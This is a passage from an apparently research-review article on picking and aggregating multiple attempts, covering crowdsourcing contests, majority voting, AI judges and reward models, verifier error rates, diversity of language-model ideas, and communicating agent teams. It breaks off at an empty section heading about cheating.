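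A likely reason the results differ from those of Girotra and colleagues is that the programmers had a verifier. They could see which submissions scored well and build on those, while the students had no reliable way to tell which ideas deserved more work. But the tasks also differed in many other ways. For example, the programmers had two weeks, while the students had half an hour of discussion. Boudreau and Lakhani ran each condition only once and warn that the better top score may not generalise. They place more weight on the trade-off, in which sharing makes reuse possible but reduces effort and narrows the search.

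### The Netflix Prize

The Netflix Prize shows that a contest can use both picking and aggregation. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for software that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Boudreau and colleagues count 5,169 individuals and teams that submitted entries.

BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a team formed by merging three earlier ones, won in 2009 with a blend of the predictions of hundreds of models. The runner-up, also a coalition of former rivals, achieved the same 10.06% improvement with a blended entry but submitted it about 20 minutes later.

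The diversity prediction theorem helps explain why blending worked, since each prediction was a number and Netflix measured accuracy by squared error. The teams used known ratings to set each model's weight rather than taking a plain average, so the blend itself depended on a reliable score. Netflix then chose between finished entries using ratings it had kept secret.

Aggregation and picking thus did different jobs. Blending produced better predictions than any single model, while the measured score showed which blends were better.

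### Screening large numbers of entries

Most contests for ideas have no automatic score, so organisers must read the entries. This takes experts' time, and their judgment can deteriorate as they work through a long list. Mistakenly rejecting a good idea wastes the benefit of a large contest, while accepting a bad one leads to further spending on prototypes and market tests.

Bell, Pescher and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?*, tested whether software could reduce this work. They used 4,191 ideas from 21 contests that the innovation company Hyve had run for large firms, and counted an idea as good if experts had rated it highly. No model they tested matched the experts in choosing the best ideas. But a simple statistical model, based largely on the words in each idea, removed 44% of the ideas while losing only 14% of the good ones. A more cautious two-step method removed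 21% without losing any first-place winner.

This screening saves a lot of reading but does little to identify the best idea. The model keeps 86% of good ideas and 56% of all ideas, so the share of good ideas rises by a factor of about 1.5. If 5% of the original ideas are good, about 8% of the remaining ones are, and experts still have to find them.

Bell and colleagues found that one of the most useful signals was how unusual an idea's wording was compared with other entries, and the model removes the more unusual ones. That may work well for consumer products, where a common idea can reflect a common need, but in research it could remove the rare approach that a large contest is meant to find. The study can't rule this out, because it measures success by agreement with experts, who may also undervalue unusual ideas. In another contest, the model predicted the choices of a company's own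 experts better than outside experts did, which suggests that experts often disagree.

### A human crowd compared with GPT-4

Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *The Crowdless Future?*, compared human entries with entries that people produced by guiding an AI model. They ran a contest for business ideas that reuse materials and reduce waste, which attracted 125 people from around the world. The researchers also prompted GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to solve the same problem. Three hundred people then each rated 13 randomly selected solutions from a pool of 234, of which 54 came from the crowd and 180 from GPT-4.

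In the 2023 version of the study, Boussioux and colleagues report that raters scored the AI solutions higher on financial and environmental value but the human solutions higher on novelty. People also produced more of the extremely novel solutions, and their texts varied more in meaning. Telling GPT-4 to make each solution different from its previous ones increased novelty without reducing value.

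For an organiser who keeps only the best entry, the higher average value of the AI solutions matters less than whether the best ones came from people or from GPT-4, which depends on how the organiser weighs novelty against value. The ratings measure how members of the public judged the ideas, not how the ideas would perform as businesses. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. The effect of the prompt may be more lasting, because it shows that the way a user asks for attempts can change how much they differ.

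### Differences between contestants and AI attempts

Rivalry does not reduce the effort behind AI attempts, so the only effect left in Terwiesch and Xu's model is the gain of μ ln n from more attempts. The falling average in TopCoder's larger rooms is therefore no reason to limit the number of AI attempts.

A similar trade-off arises if the user has a fixed budget for computation, because dividing it equally among n attempts leaves each with 1/n of the total. If quality depends on computation as it depends on effort in the model, the expected quality of the best attempt changes by (μ − θ) ln n. Many short attempts are then better than a few long ones only if μ is larger than θ, meaning that chance differences between attempts matter more than the work that goes into each. The TopCoder results suggest that this is more likely for problems without a standard method.

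Copies of one model share the same training, so their attempts probably vary less in quality than entries from different people. If half the variance in quality among human entries comes from differences between people, and copies of a model lack those differences, the best of 100 attempts by copies is only about as good as the best of 16 entries from independent people with the same average quality.

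Contestants also decide whether to enter. In the computational biology contest, most people never submitted a program, and some may have stayed out because they had no promising approach. A model usually produces an attempt when asked, so the verifier may have to reject many more hopeless attempts than in a contest.

Judging still costs money, and this matters more when attempts are cheap. Suppose each review costs k, in the same units as an entry's value, and the reviewer makes no mistakes. The net benefit of n attempts is then μ ln n − kn plus a constant, and it is largest when n = μ/k. If μ is worth $1,000 and an expert review costs $10, the best number of attempts is 100, even if generating them is free. An automatic test that costs one cent would justify 100,000. An inaccurate reviewer lowers the best number further, because each additional attempt then adds less to the quality of the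 chosen entry.

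## Experiments with language models on problems with known answers

Researchers can check attempts at a benchmark problem against an answer key, whereas the organiser of a contest seldom learns whether the winning entry was the best. The key usually covers only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches it by faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

### Coverage compared with the vote

In 2024, Brown and colleagues ran an early large test, drawing up to 10,000 attempts per problem from language models. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, kept rising with more attempts, but the accuracy of majority voting and of selection by reward models stopped improving after several hundred. Brown and colleagues published the attempts, so others could measure the gap between coverage and accuracy more closely.

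Two re-analyses in 2026 compared coverage with the accuracy of voting. Iyengar used the published attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, at 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Coverage reached 98%, while the vote's accuracy stayed near 43%. Bay and Yearick used a separate set of attempts by an even smaller 2024 model at the 500 problems of MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Coverage was 88% after 256 attempts per problem, but the vote's accuracy had levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts.

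*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for two larger models from 2024. The table combines these figures with the re-analyses. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Problems | Model | Attempts | One attempt | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
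| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 27% | 43% | 98% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 50% | 70% | 99% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 78% | 82% | 99% |
| GPQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 28% | 31% | 95% |
| GPQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 43% | 47% | 81% |

The gap between the vote's accuracy and coverage shrinks as models get better at a benchmark. On MATH-500, the gap is over 40 points for the smallest model and under 20 for the largest.

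The GPQA figures overstate what picking could achieve. Each question has four answer options, so random guessing would almost always produce the right answer within 100 attempts. The weaker model even has higher coverage, probably because its answers vary more. Coverage is more informative on MATH, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

### How often real verifiers are wrong

A perfect verifier would close the whole gap, but real ones make many mistakes. Iyengar examined eight AI judges that assessed the answers a 2024 Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave to MATH-500 problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.8.

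The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers fooled six or more of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted wrong answers independently at the average rate, about 15% would have.

Tests for programs become less reliable as the generator improves. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks, and a later version, HumanEval+, adds many more tests for each. Iyengar used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to decide which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, from 2024. Ranking 17 models by this false acceptance rate gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs tend to fail only in unusual cases, which a short list of tests misses.

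GPT-4o still solves far more of these tasks, so its accepted programs are not necessarily worse on average. False acceptances lower precision mainly on problems that are hard for the model. If one attempt in 20 is correct and the tests accept every correct program, the precision ceiling is 78% with a false acceptance rate of 1.5% and 15% with a rate of 31%.

If a verifier gives a score, a user can correct much of this effect by setting a separate cutoff for each generator, but a fixed set of tests has no cutoff to adjust. Iyengar compared wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those from a smaller one. With the same cutoff for both, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the cutoff for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more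 often.

An AI judge can also lower the success rate by rejecting correct attempts. Iyengar used a 2025 agent's published attempts at 492 of the 500 real software faults in SWE-bench Verified. An AI judge had estimated the probability that each repair was correct. A single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. When the system submitted only repairs that the judge rated at 50% or higher, success fell to 25.1%, because the judge had rejected almost a quarter of the correct repairs and there was no other attempt to submit. The benchmark gives no credit for withholding a bad repair, though a real user might prefer no repair to a wrong one.

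With one attempt, it was best to submit every repair. The best cutoff was lenient with two attempts and stricter with four or more. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-rated repair did better than any fixed cutoff.

The same data show why a verifier's overall accuracy can mislead. Given a random correct repair and a random wrong one, the judge rated the correct one higher 79% of the time. When both repairs were for the same fault, this fell to 75%. The judge tended to rate repairs of easier faults higher, which raises the first figure but does not help it choose between repairs of the same fault.

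### Voting among judges

An obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to take the majority verdict of several. In theory, with many attempts, majority voting raises the precision ceiling only if it lowers the ratio of false to true acceptances. Iyengar tested this by comparing one verdict with the majority of nine, sending each verdict request to a judge chosen at random from the panel of eight.

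| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in right answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Effect on the ceiling | fell on 61% of problems | rose on 86% of problems |
| Average ceiling | 72% before and after | 57% to 64% |
| Change in success, 4 attempts | about none | +1.2 points |
| Change in success, 16 attempts | about none | +3.3 points |
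| Change in success, 64 attempts | about none | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, most of the judges accept many of the same wrong answers, so a majority vote accepts them more consistently than a single judge does. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes are more scattered and partly cancel out.

Extra verdicts also use computation that could be used for more attempts. If a verdict takes as much computation as an attempt, always asking for nine verdicts was 1.7 points worse on MATH-500 and 3.8 points worse on GPQA than the best split of the budget between attempts and verdicts. Always asking for one verdict was 0.1 and 2.6 points worse, respectively. Even on GPQA, where a larger panel helps, the best number of verdicts was often below nine.

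Judges like these do not clearly beat an ordinary vote over the answers. On MATH-500, picking an answer with them succeeded about 81% of the time, while Lee and colleagues report 82% for the vote, using attempts from the same public release.

### Plain votes against trained scorers

Picking the best attempt with a reward model trained to score mathematical reasoning does not always beat a vote either. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, tested seven such reward models on attempts by five small models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. With 32 attempts per MATH problem, the vote was right 57.1% of the time on average. Picking the top-scoring attempt from the same 32 was right 52.7% of the time with one reward model, but 61.8% with another of the same size.

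Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, paired three small language models from 2024 with two reward models. With 128 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, voting beat best-of-N in five of the six pairings, by 0.7 to 9.1 points. They also tested one of these pairings on four other benchmarks. Best-of-N did better on three, but by at most 1.5 points, little more than the margin of error.

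The result held for a somewhat newer generator, Qwen3-4B from 2025. Di and colleagues gave it 500 attempts per problem on MATH-500, and the vote reached 86.4% and best-of-N 83.6%. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the vote did poorly at any number of attempts, while best-of-N tended to get worse as the number rose from 100 to 2,000. The theory predicts such a decline when a scorer overrates a few rare wrong answers.

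*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, October 2026) helps explain these mixed results. Korman trained a verifier that calculates how probable an attempt's reasoning is, given the question and the proposed answer. Reasoning that fits its answer poorly gets a low score. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from 2025, generated 32 attempts per problem. Korman left out problems on which all attempts were right or all were wrong, because every method does equally well on those, and split the rest by whether more or less than half of the attempts were correct.

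| Problems | Number | Best-of-32 | Vote | Random attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct attempts in the minority | 141 | 38% | 19% | 22% |
| GSM8K, correct attempts in the majority | 331 | 93% | 99.7% | 85% |
| Countdown, correct attempts in the minority | 1,387 | 93% | 39% | 20% |
| Countdown, correct attempts in the majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 82% |

On GSM8K, picking gained about 27 problems in the first group and lost about 23 in the second, so the overall difference was negligible (76.5% to 75.4%). Using the better method for each group would raise accuracy to about 81%, but a user can't tell which group a problem belongs to without the answer key.

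In Countdown, the task is to combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Picking the best attempt scored 97% overall and voting scored 75%, because the verifier made few mistakes in either group. A Countdown answer contains most of the solution, so the verifier can compare more than a single number with the reasoning. In practice, no one would need to vote on such problems, because a short program could check the answers exactly.

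The vote still succeeded on 39% of the Countdown problems in the minority group, because the wrong answers there were scattered.

### Weighted voting

Voting and scoring fail on different problems, so several methods combine them. The simplest is a weighted vote in which each attempt counts in proportion to its score.

Using the raw score as the weight is a fairly arbitrary choice. Kuang and colleagues derive a better one by asking which answer is most probable given all the attempts and their scores. If a particular answer is right, then every attempt that gives it is correct and all the others are wrong. Suppose the attempts and scores are independent, a share q of attempts is correct and there are m possible answers, with all wrong ones equally likely. The best rule is then a weighted vote in which each attempt counts for

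ln(R) + ln(q(m − 1)/(1 − q))

Here R is how much more common the attempt's score is among correct attempts than among wrong ones. For example, if q is 40% and there are five possible answers, the second term is about 1. An attempt whose score is three times as common among correct attempts gets a weight of 2.1. If the score is ten times as common among wrong attempts, the weight is −1.3, so the attempt counts against its own answer. Ordinary voting and best-of-N cannot use a bad score in this way.

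In practice, q and R vary between problems and are hard to estimate. Kuang and colleagues found that a simpler rule worked better. It converts each score to log-odds and subtracts a constant, chosen using 1,000 problems with known answers, so attempts below a certain score count negatively. The table shows average accuracy on MATH for the five generators, with the same 32 attempts per problem in every row.

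| Reward model | Vote | Best-of-32 | Weighted by raw score | Weighted with negative votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

With the weakest reward model, the adjusted rule does about as well as the vote, and with the better ones it beats both the vote and best-of-32. A user who is unsure of a reward model therefore risks less with this rule than with best-of-N. Across all 35 pairings of generator and reward model, the adjusted rule matches the accuracy of raw-score weighting with about 37% of the computation on MATH and 21% on MATH-500.

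Weighting votes by raw score can greatly reduce accuracy. In one of Rakhsha and colleagues' tests, on common-sense questions, this method was right only 55% of the time, while both the plain vote and best-of-N exceeded 76%. One possible cause is that some reward models give negative scores, in which case additional votes lower an answer's total.

### Filtering and resampling

Best-of-Majority, from Di and colleagues, first discards every answer whose share of the attempts is below a cutoff, then picks from the rest by score. In the experiments, each answer's score was the average score of all the attempts that gave it.

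In their MATH-500 test with Qwen3-4B, the mildest cutoff was 0.3%. With 500 attempts, this removes only answers that appear once, yet it raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.0%. Much of the harm in best-of-N therefore came from answers the generator produced only once.

With the best cutoff, 1.5%, Best-of-Majority solved 87.4% of the 500 problems, which is five more problems than the vote solved. Di and colleagues found this cutoff by comparing results on the same problems, so a user who had to set it in advance might gain less. The advantage was clearer on AIME, where Best-of-Majority beat both the vote and best-of-N with 200 or more attempts and did not get much worse as attempts were added.

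Majority-of-the-Bests, from Rakhsha and colleagues, needs no cutoff. It is motivated by the role of luck in best-of-N, where a new batch of attempts may have a different winner. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions, repeated runs of best-of-64 chose the right answer between 10% and 90% of the time. If the right answer wins more often than any other answer, a vote among the winners of many runs would find it reliably, but running best-of-N many times takes a lot of compute.

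The method imitates those runs by reusing one batch of N attempts. It draws thousands of random subsets from the batch, takes the top-scoring attempt in each subset, and returns the answer that these attempts give most often. An attempt can appear in many subsets, and the extra computation is negligible.

The size of the subsets controls the balance between votes and scores. With subsets of one attempt, the method is an ordinary vote. If the subsets are as large as the original batch, the top-scoring attempt appears in about 63% of them and wins each time, so the method gives the same result as best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues get good results with subsets of about √N attempts. For a batch of 128, the top-scoring attempt appears in only about 8% of subsets that size. If its answer is wrong and no other attempt shares it, a right answer that several attempts reached with good scores can easily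 beat it.

Majority-of-the-Bests beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of generator, reward model and benchmark. On MATH-500 the improvement ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 points. The method gained 2 to 5 points over voting and 0 to 2.5 points over weighting by raw score. The improvement over best-of-N is largest when the right answer usually wins but not always. If a wrong answer wins most often, the method returns it almost every time, while best-of-N would sometimes return the right one.

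Another approach is to train a verifier that evaluates all the attempts together. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built a small network that takes as input the generator's internal representations of all its answers and estimates the probability that each is correct. It can learn how much weight to give to agreement among the answers instead of following a fixed rule. With 64 attempts by a small 2025 model, it was up to 6% more accurate than the best of the methods they compared it with. It also let the system stop early and reach the same accuracy in less than half the time.

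### Pooling verifiers without an answer key

Most of these methods need some problems with known answers to adjust weights or train a scorer. FUSE, a method by Lee and colleagues, combines several verifiers without known answers. It estimates how reliable each verifier is from how often the verifiers agree.

Suppose each verifier records +1 for an attempt it accepts and −1 for one it rejects, and that their mistakes are independent. Two verifiers then agree more often than chance only because both respond to whether the attempt is correct. The covariance of their verdicts equals u₁u₂, where u is larger for more accurate verifiers. With a third verifier there are three covariances and three unknowns, so

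u₁² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃

where C₁₂ is the covariance between verifiers 1 and 2, and so on. For example, covariances of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 give values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If half the attempts are correct, these correspond to verifiers that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. When the share of correct attempts is unknown, the method estimates it from how the verdicts vary three at a time.

This calculation also requires most of the verifiers to be better than chance, because a group that is usually wrong would produce the same covariances as one that is usually right.

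Real verifiers share mistakes, and an older method that assumes they are independent did worse than a simple average of the scores in seven of ten tests. FUSE therefore adds two steps. Before estimating reliability, it adjusts each verifier's score threshold for accepting an attempt so that the verdicts look as independent as possible. Afterwards, it uses the estimates to calculate how likely each attempt is to be correct, fits a combined score to those probabilities, and returns the attempt with the highest combined score.

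With up to 33 verifiers and 100 attempts by Llama 3.3 70B, FUSE was right on 66.8% of GPQA questions. Averaging the verifiers' scores gave 60.1%, and voting over the attempts gave 47.4%. On MATH-500, FUSE scored 92.8%, barely above averaging at 92.4% but ten points above voting. FUSE did about as well as Weaver, a 2025 method that needs the answers to some of the questions.

The results on GPQA depend heavily on how the verifiers are combined, and the published figures conflict. Lee and colleagues report 66.4% for Weaver. Iyengar used the combined scores in Weaver's public release and found that the top-scoring attempt was right only about 43% of the time, no better than an attempt chosen at random. The two studies probably calculated the combined score differently.

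### Newer models and harder questions

Lee and colleagues also tested newer models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. They drew 50 attempts per question from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Google's leading model in late 2025, and had seven models judge the attempts. They kept 649 questions that had at least one correct attempt, so a perfect verifier would score 100%.

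| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random attempt | 52.1% |
| Average of the judges' scores | 51.4% |
| Best single judge, chosen with the answer key (GPT-5.2) | 53.5% |
| FUSE | 54.3% |

Choosing attempts with FUSE got about 14 more questions right than choosing at random. This closed less than 5% of the gap between a random attempt and a perfect verifier, whereas on MATH-500 with Llama 3.3 70B, FUSE closed over 70%. Averaging the judges did slightly worse than choosing at random. Part of the remaining gap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since a good verifier would reject an attempt that matches a wrong answer in the key.

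The gap between coverage and selection has narrowed on older benchmarks, where newer models and verifiers make few mistakes, but not on the hardest questions. This fits the theory, because a verifier needs a lower false acceptance rate when correct attempts are rarer, and a strong model's wrong attempts are harder to detect. The newest generator tested was Gemini 3 Pro, so these tests don't show whether the stronger models released during 2026 are better at recognising right answers to the hardest questions.

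### Choosing a method with a pilot

No single method performs best in all of these tests, so Iyengar proposes choosing one by experiment. The planning method, SPLIT, first runs a pilot on problems with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 attempts at each. From the pilot it estimates how problem difficulty varies, how often the verifier accepts right and wrong attempts, and how strongly the failures of different models or judges are correlated. It then calculates the expected success of each way to divide a fixed budget among generators, attempts and verdicts, and selects the best.

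Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half of the problems in each benchmark and tested it on the other half. In every setting, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best plan that anyone could have chosen in hindsight. Each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting:

- *Always use the strongest model* lost about 12 points on MATH.
- *Always ask for one verdict* was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA.
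- *Always accept repairs rated at 50% or higher* lost 2.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Some of these comparisons overstate SPLIT's advantage. The MATH test used a simulated verifier, and the strongest-model rule lost so heavily because it submitted nothing when the budget was too small for a single attempt by the larger model. A sensible user would switch to the smaller model. The results also depend on the version of SPLIT. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the judge was equally accurate on all faults lost 2.4 points, almost as much as the fixed cutoff. A version that let accuracy vary lost 0.3 points, and choosing between the two automatically lost 0.6.

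SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are inaccurate. On MATH, its worst forecast among the available plans was off by 11 points on average, but the plan it chose lost only 0.5 points. Most of the error affected all plans equally, so their order hardly changed. Ignoring shared mistakes did affect the order, and made the losses 1.2 to 4.8 times as large.

The pilot must resemble the problems and models that the user will work with. When Iyengar used the oldest of 175 systems tested on SWE-bench Verified to predict how many faults the later ones would repair, small pilots gave forecasts that were much too low. A matching pilot is harder to build for open research problems, because they have no answer key. A research group could use recently solved problems, but these are probably easier than open ones. Correct attempts would then be more common in the pilot, so a verifier that seemed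 reliable enough there might not be in real use.

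## Experiments on variety, communication and merging among AI attempts

Extra attempts raise coverage only if some of them contain something earlier ones lacked. Even independent attempts by one model can be very similar. If a model proposes the same idea 80% of the time, a thousand independent attempts contain about 800 copies of it.

### Shared errors among different models

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the variety gained by using several of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

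Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of voters.

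*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or have the same underlying design. More accurate models also share more errors. Switching models may therefore add less variety as models improve, although part of this overlap may arise because better models choose wrong answers that are nearly right.

### Repetition among ideas

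*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. Groups of the 50 most similar responses came from about eight different models on average. In the paper's best-known example, the models wrote metaphors about time, and most compared it to a river or a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this evidence is weaker than it looks. They confirmed the repetition when they reran the metaphor test with 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river. But time produced some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics they tried. The similarity scores also partly reflect a shared topic and format. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas exceeded the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded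 it two to three times as often, which suggests some real repetition, but nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared the variety of AI-generated research ideas with that of human papers. Tang and Yang used five agent systems and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Each run started from five published papers, and the prompts asked for something novel. They measured variety as the average distance between the numerical representations of two ideas in the same area. It was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from different models were only slightly further apart, at 0.570.

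This difference is modest, but it may understate how repetitive the agents are, because they started from many different sets of papers. A thousand runs from the same five papers would probably be less varied. Average distance is also a poor measure of how many unusual ideas a collection contains, and that number matters most when a verifier will pick only one idea.

Each idea in a collection can look new even if the collection has little variety. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), expert reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas.

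More computation per idea does not necessarily increase variety. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that when two models reasoned at length before answering, their ideas became less varied. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), an agent that repeatedly revised product ideas to make them bolder also made them much more alike. Variety was 0.575 with this agent and 0.739 when a person chose the problem and an AI agent proposed the solution. People working without AI produced the most varied ideas. These results suggest giving each attempt a different starting point, as Anthropic did when it assigned research directions to agents in a study of automated alignment research.

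### Variety in machine-learning research

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether variety leads to better results on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. The agents first draft up to five ideas, then debug and improve them. The researchers recorded the type of machine-learning model used in each of these ideas and measured variety as the entropy of the types. An entropy of 3 bits corresponds to eight equally common types, and 4 bits to 16.

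The study covered about 11,000 attempts by agents based on six language models. Across runs of the whole benchmark, the correlation between variety and the share of attempts that won a medal was 0.57. However, the runs formed two clusters, one with stronger language models and one with weaker ones. The stronger models may have had more varied ideas but won more medals for other reasons. In *FML-bench* (2025), a similar set of research tasks, agents that explored more widely tended to do better than others using the same language model, but variety did not reliably predict which language model would do best.

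Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore changed variety directly. They ran two agent systems on 22 of the competitions, with ten runs each. The normal prompts asked for different ideas, from simple to advanced, while the altered prompts asked for similar ones. With the altered prompts, agents used at most two types of model in their first five ideas on 70% of the competitions, up from 40% with the normal ones.

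| | Greedy search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Medals, normal prompts | 45.5% | 47.0% |
| Medals, similar ideas | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Valid submissions, normal prompts | 98% | 98% |
| Valid submissions, similar ideas | 92% | 90% |

Two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form accounted for roughly half of the fall in medals. In these, the agents with similar ideas kept trying to train the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The agents with varied ideas sometimes made the same mistake but also tried methods that worked. Variety thus helped partly by reducing the risk that an agent would try only methods it could not carry out. This benefit may shrink as agents become better programmers.

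The experiment only reduced variety below its normal level, so it does not show that increasing variety above that level would win more medals. The agents could also measure how well each idea worked. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that variety helps only when the selection method is good enough, and proposes a threshold for how good it must be.

### Teams that share their work

Agents that read each other's work while they are still searching usually become more alike. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared 108 groups of communicating agents with matching agents that worked alone. Over ten rounds, the variance of the agents' opinions fell by 44% on average without communication and by 70% to 86% with it. In *TUMIX* (2025), agents revised their answers after seeing those of others. Average accuracy rose, but coverage fell because the agents abandoned some correct answers.

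In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) found that sharing can be worth this loss if agents can measure their progress. The agents in each team were identical, had no leader or assigned roles, and shared files, a message log and a record of scores. The researchers instructed each agent to begin with a different approach and to adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better. Even then, the agent had to keep one meaningful variation of its own.

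The first test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules an agent must work out by playing. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models solve the games too easily to show a difference. The table gives the average success rate over 25 games.

| Agents | Communicating team | Same number, independent | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
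| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

A team of three therefore did as well as about four times as many independent agents, and a team of five as well as nearly seven times as many. These multiples are imprecise because the published rates imply that single agents solved only three of the games, two of them just once each in 64 trials. One more or one fewer success would have changed the multiples considerably. The advantage of communication is clearer in individual games. In one game, 13 of 20 teams of five succeeded, while single agents failed in all 64 trials.

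The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens (units of text) as the same number of independent agents. But to match the teams' success rates, independent agents would have needed 3.8 times as many tokens as the team of three and 4.9 times as many as the team of five.

The second test was to pack irregular pieces made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The agents wrote a packing program, which was scored on 70 hidden cases by the average share of the rectangle that the pieces filled. In three hours, the best of 20 teams of three reached 0.945, while the best of 60 single agents reached 0.883. The previous record was 0.894.

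According to the winning team's log, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most filled squares, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the description, wrote a faster version and tried more orientations for each piece, which raised the score above 0.90. A third agent extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the rectangle. The best single agent also tried the contact rule but did not get as far with it.

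Teams of four also did better in runs of up to 72 hours, by 0.922 to 0.893 with one model and 0.910 to 0.891 with another. But the longer runs scored lower than the best three-hour team, probably because there were only two teams per model. All of these figures come from the best runs, so they do not measure how well a typical team would do.

The third test was to make the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had a program of 1,957 bytes. The best program from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461. Near the end, one agent's design had fallen behind the team's best, but combining it with part of another agent's design produced a new record. The team's program scored 99.41% on 10,000 test images, one image above the requirement. Both the team and the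 independent agents could submit programs repeatedly and learn whether they passed, so the accuracy of the team's program on new images may be slightly lower.

### Why sharing progress helps

Park and colleagues explain the advantage of sharing results with a simple model in which a task has two stages. Agent A needs one hour for the first stage and nine for the second, while agent B needs eight for the first and two for the second. Working independently, each finishes in ten hours. If they share results, A finishes the first stage in one hour and B then finishes the second in two, for a total of three hours.

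The benefit grows with the number of stages. Suppose a task has ten stages, and an agent working on any stage has the same chance of finishing it at every moment and takes one hour on average. A team of five finishes all ten stages within four hours 99.5% of the time. At least one of five independent agents does so only 4% of the time. The model assumes that agents recognize progress without error, can reuse each other's work without losing time, and keep searching in different ways. If they all try the same thing, they are no faster than one agent.

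Independent agents did better than teams when computation was limited. On ARC-AGI-3, they led until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens, because the teams put effort into coordination before it improved their results. In two of the games, Park and colleagues divided one agent's allowance of moves among a team of five, and the team did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance.

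Teams also had no advantage over independent agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computing tasks where agents often cannot tell whether a partial solution is an improvement. A single agent succeeded 52.5% of the time and a team of two 60.7%, while at least one of two independent agents succeeded on 62.4% of the tasks. However, the last figure is coverage, so someone must still choose between the two agents' results. The team returned a single result, and a user without a good verifier might still prefer it.

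### How cheating spreads

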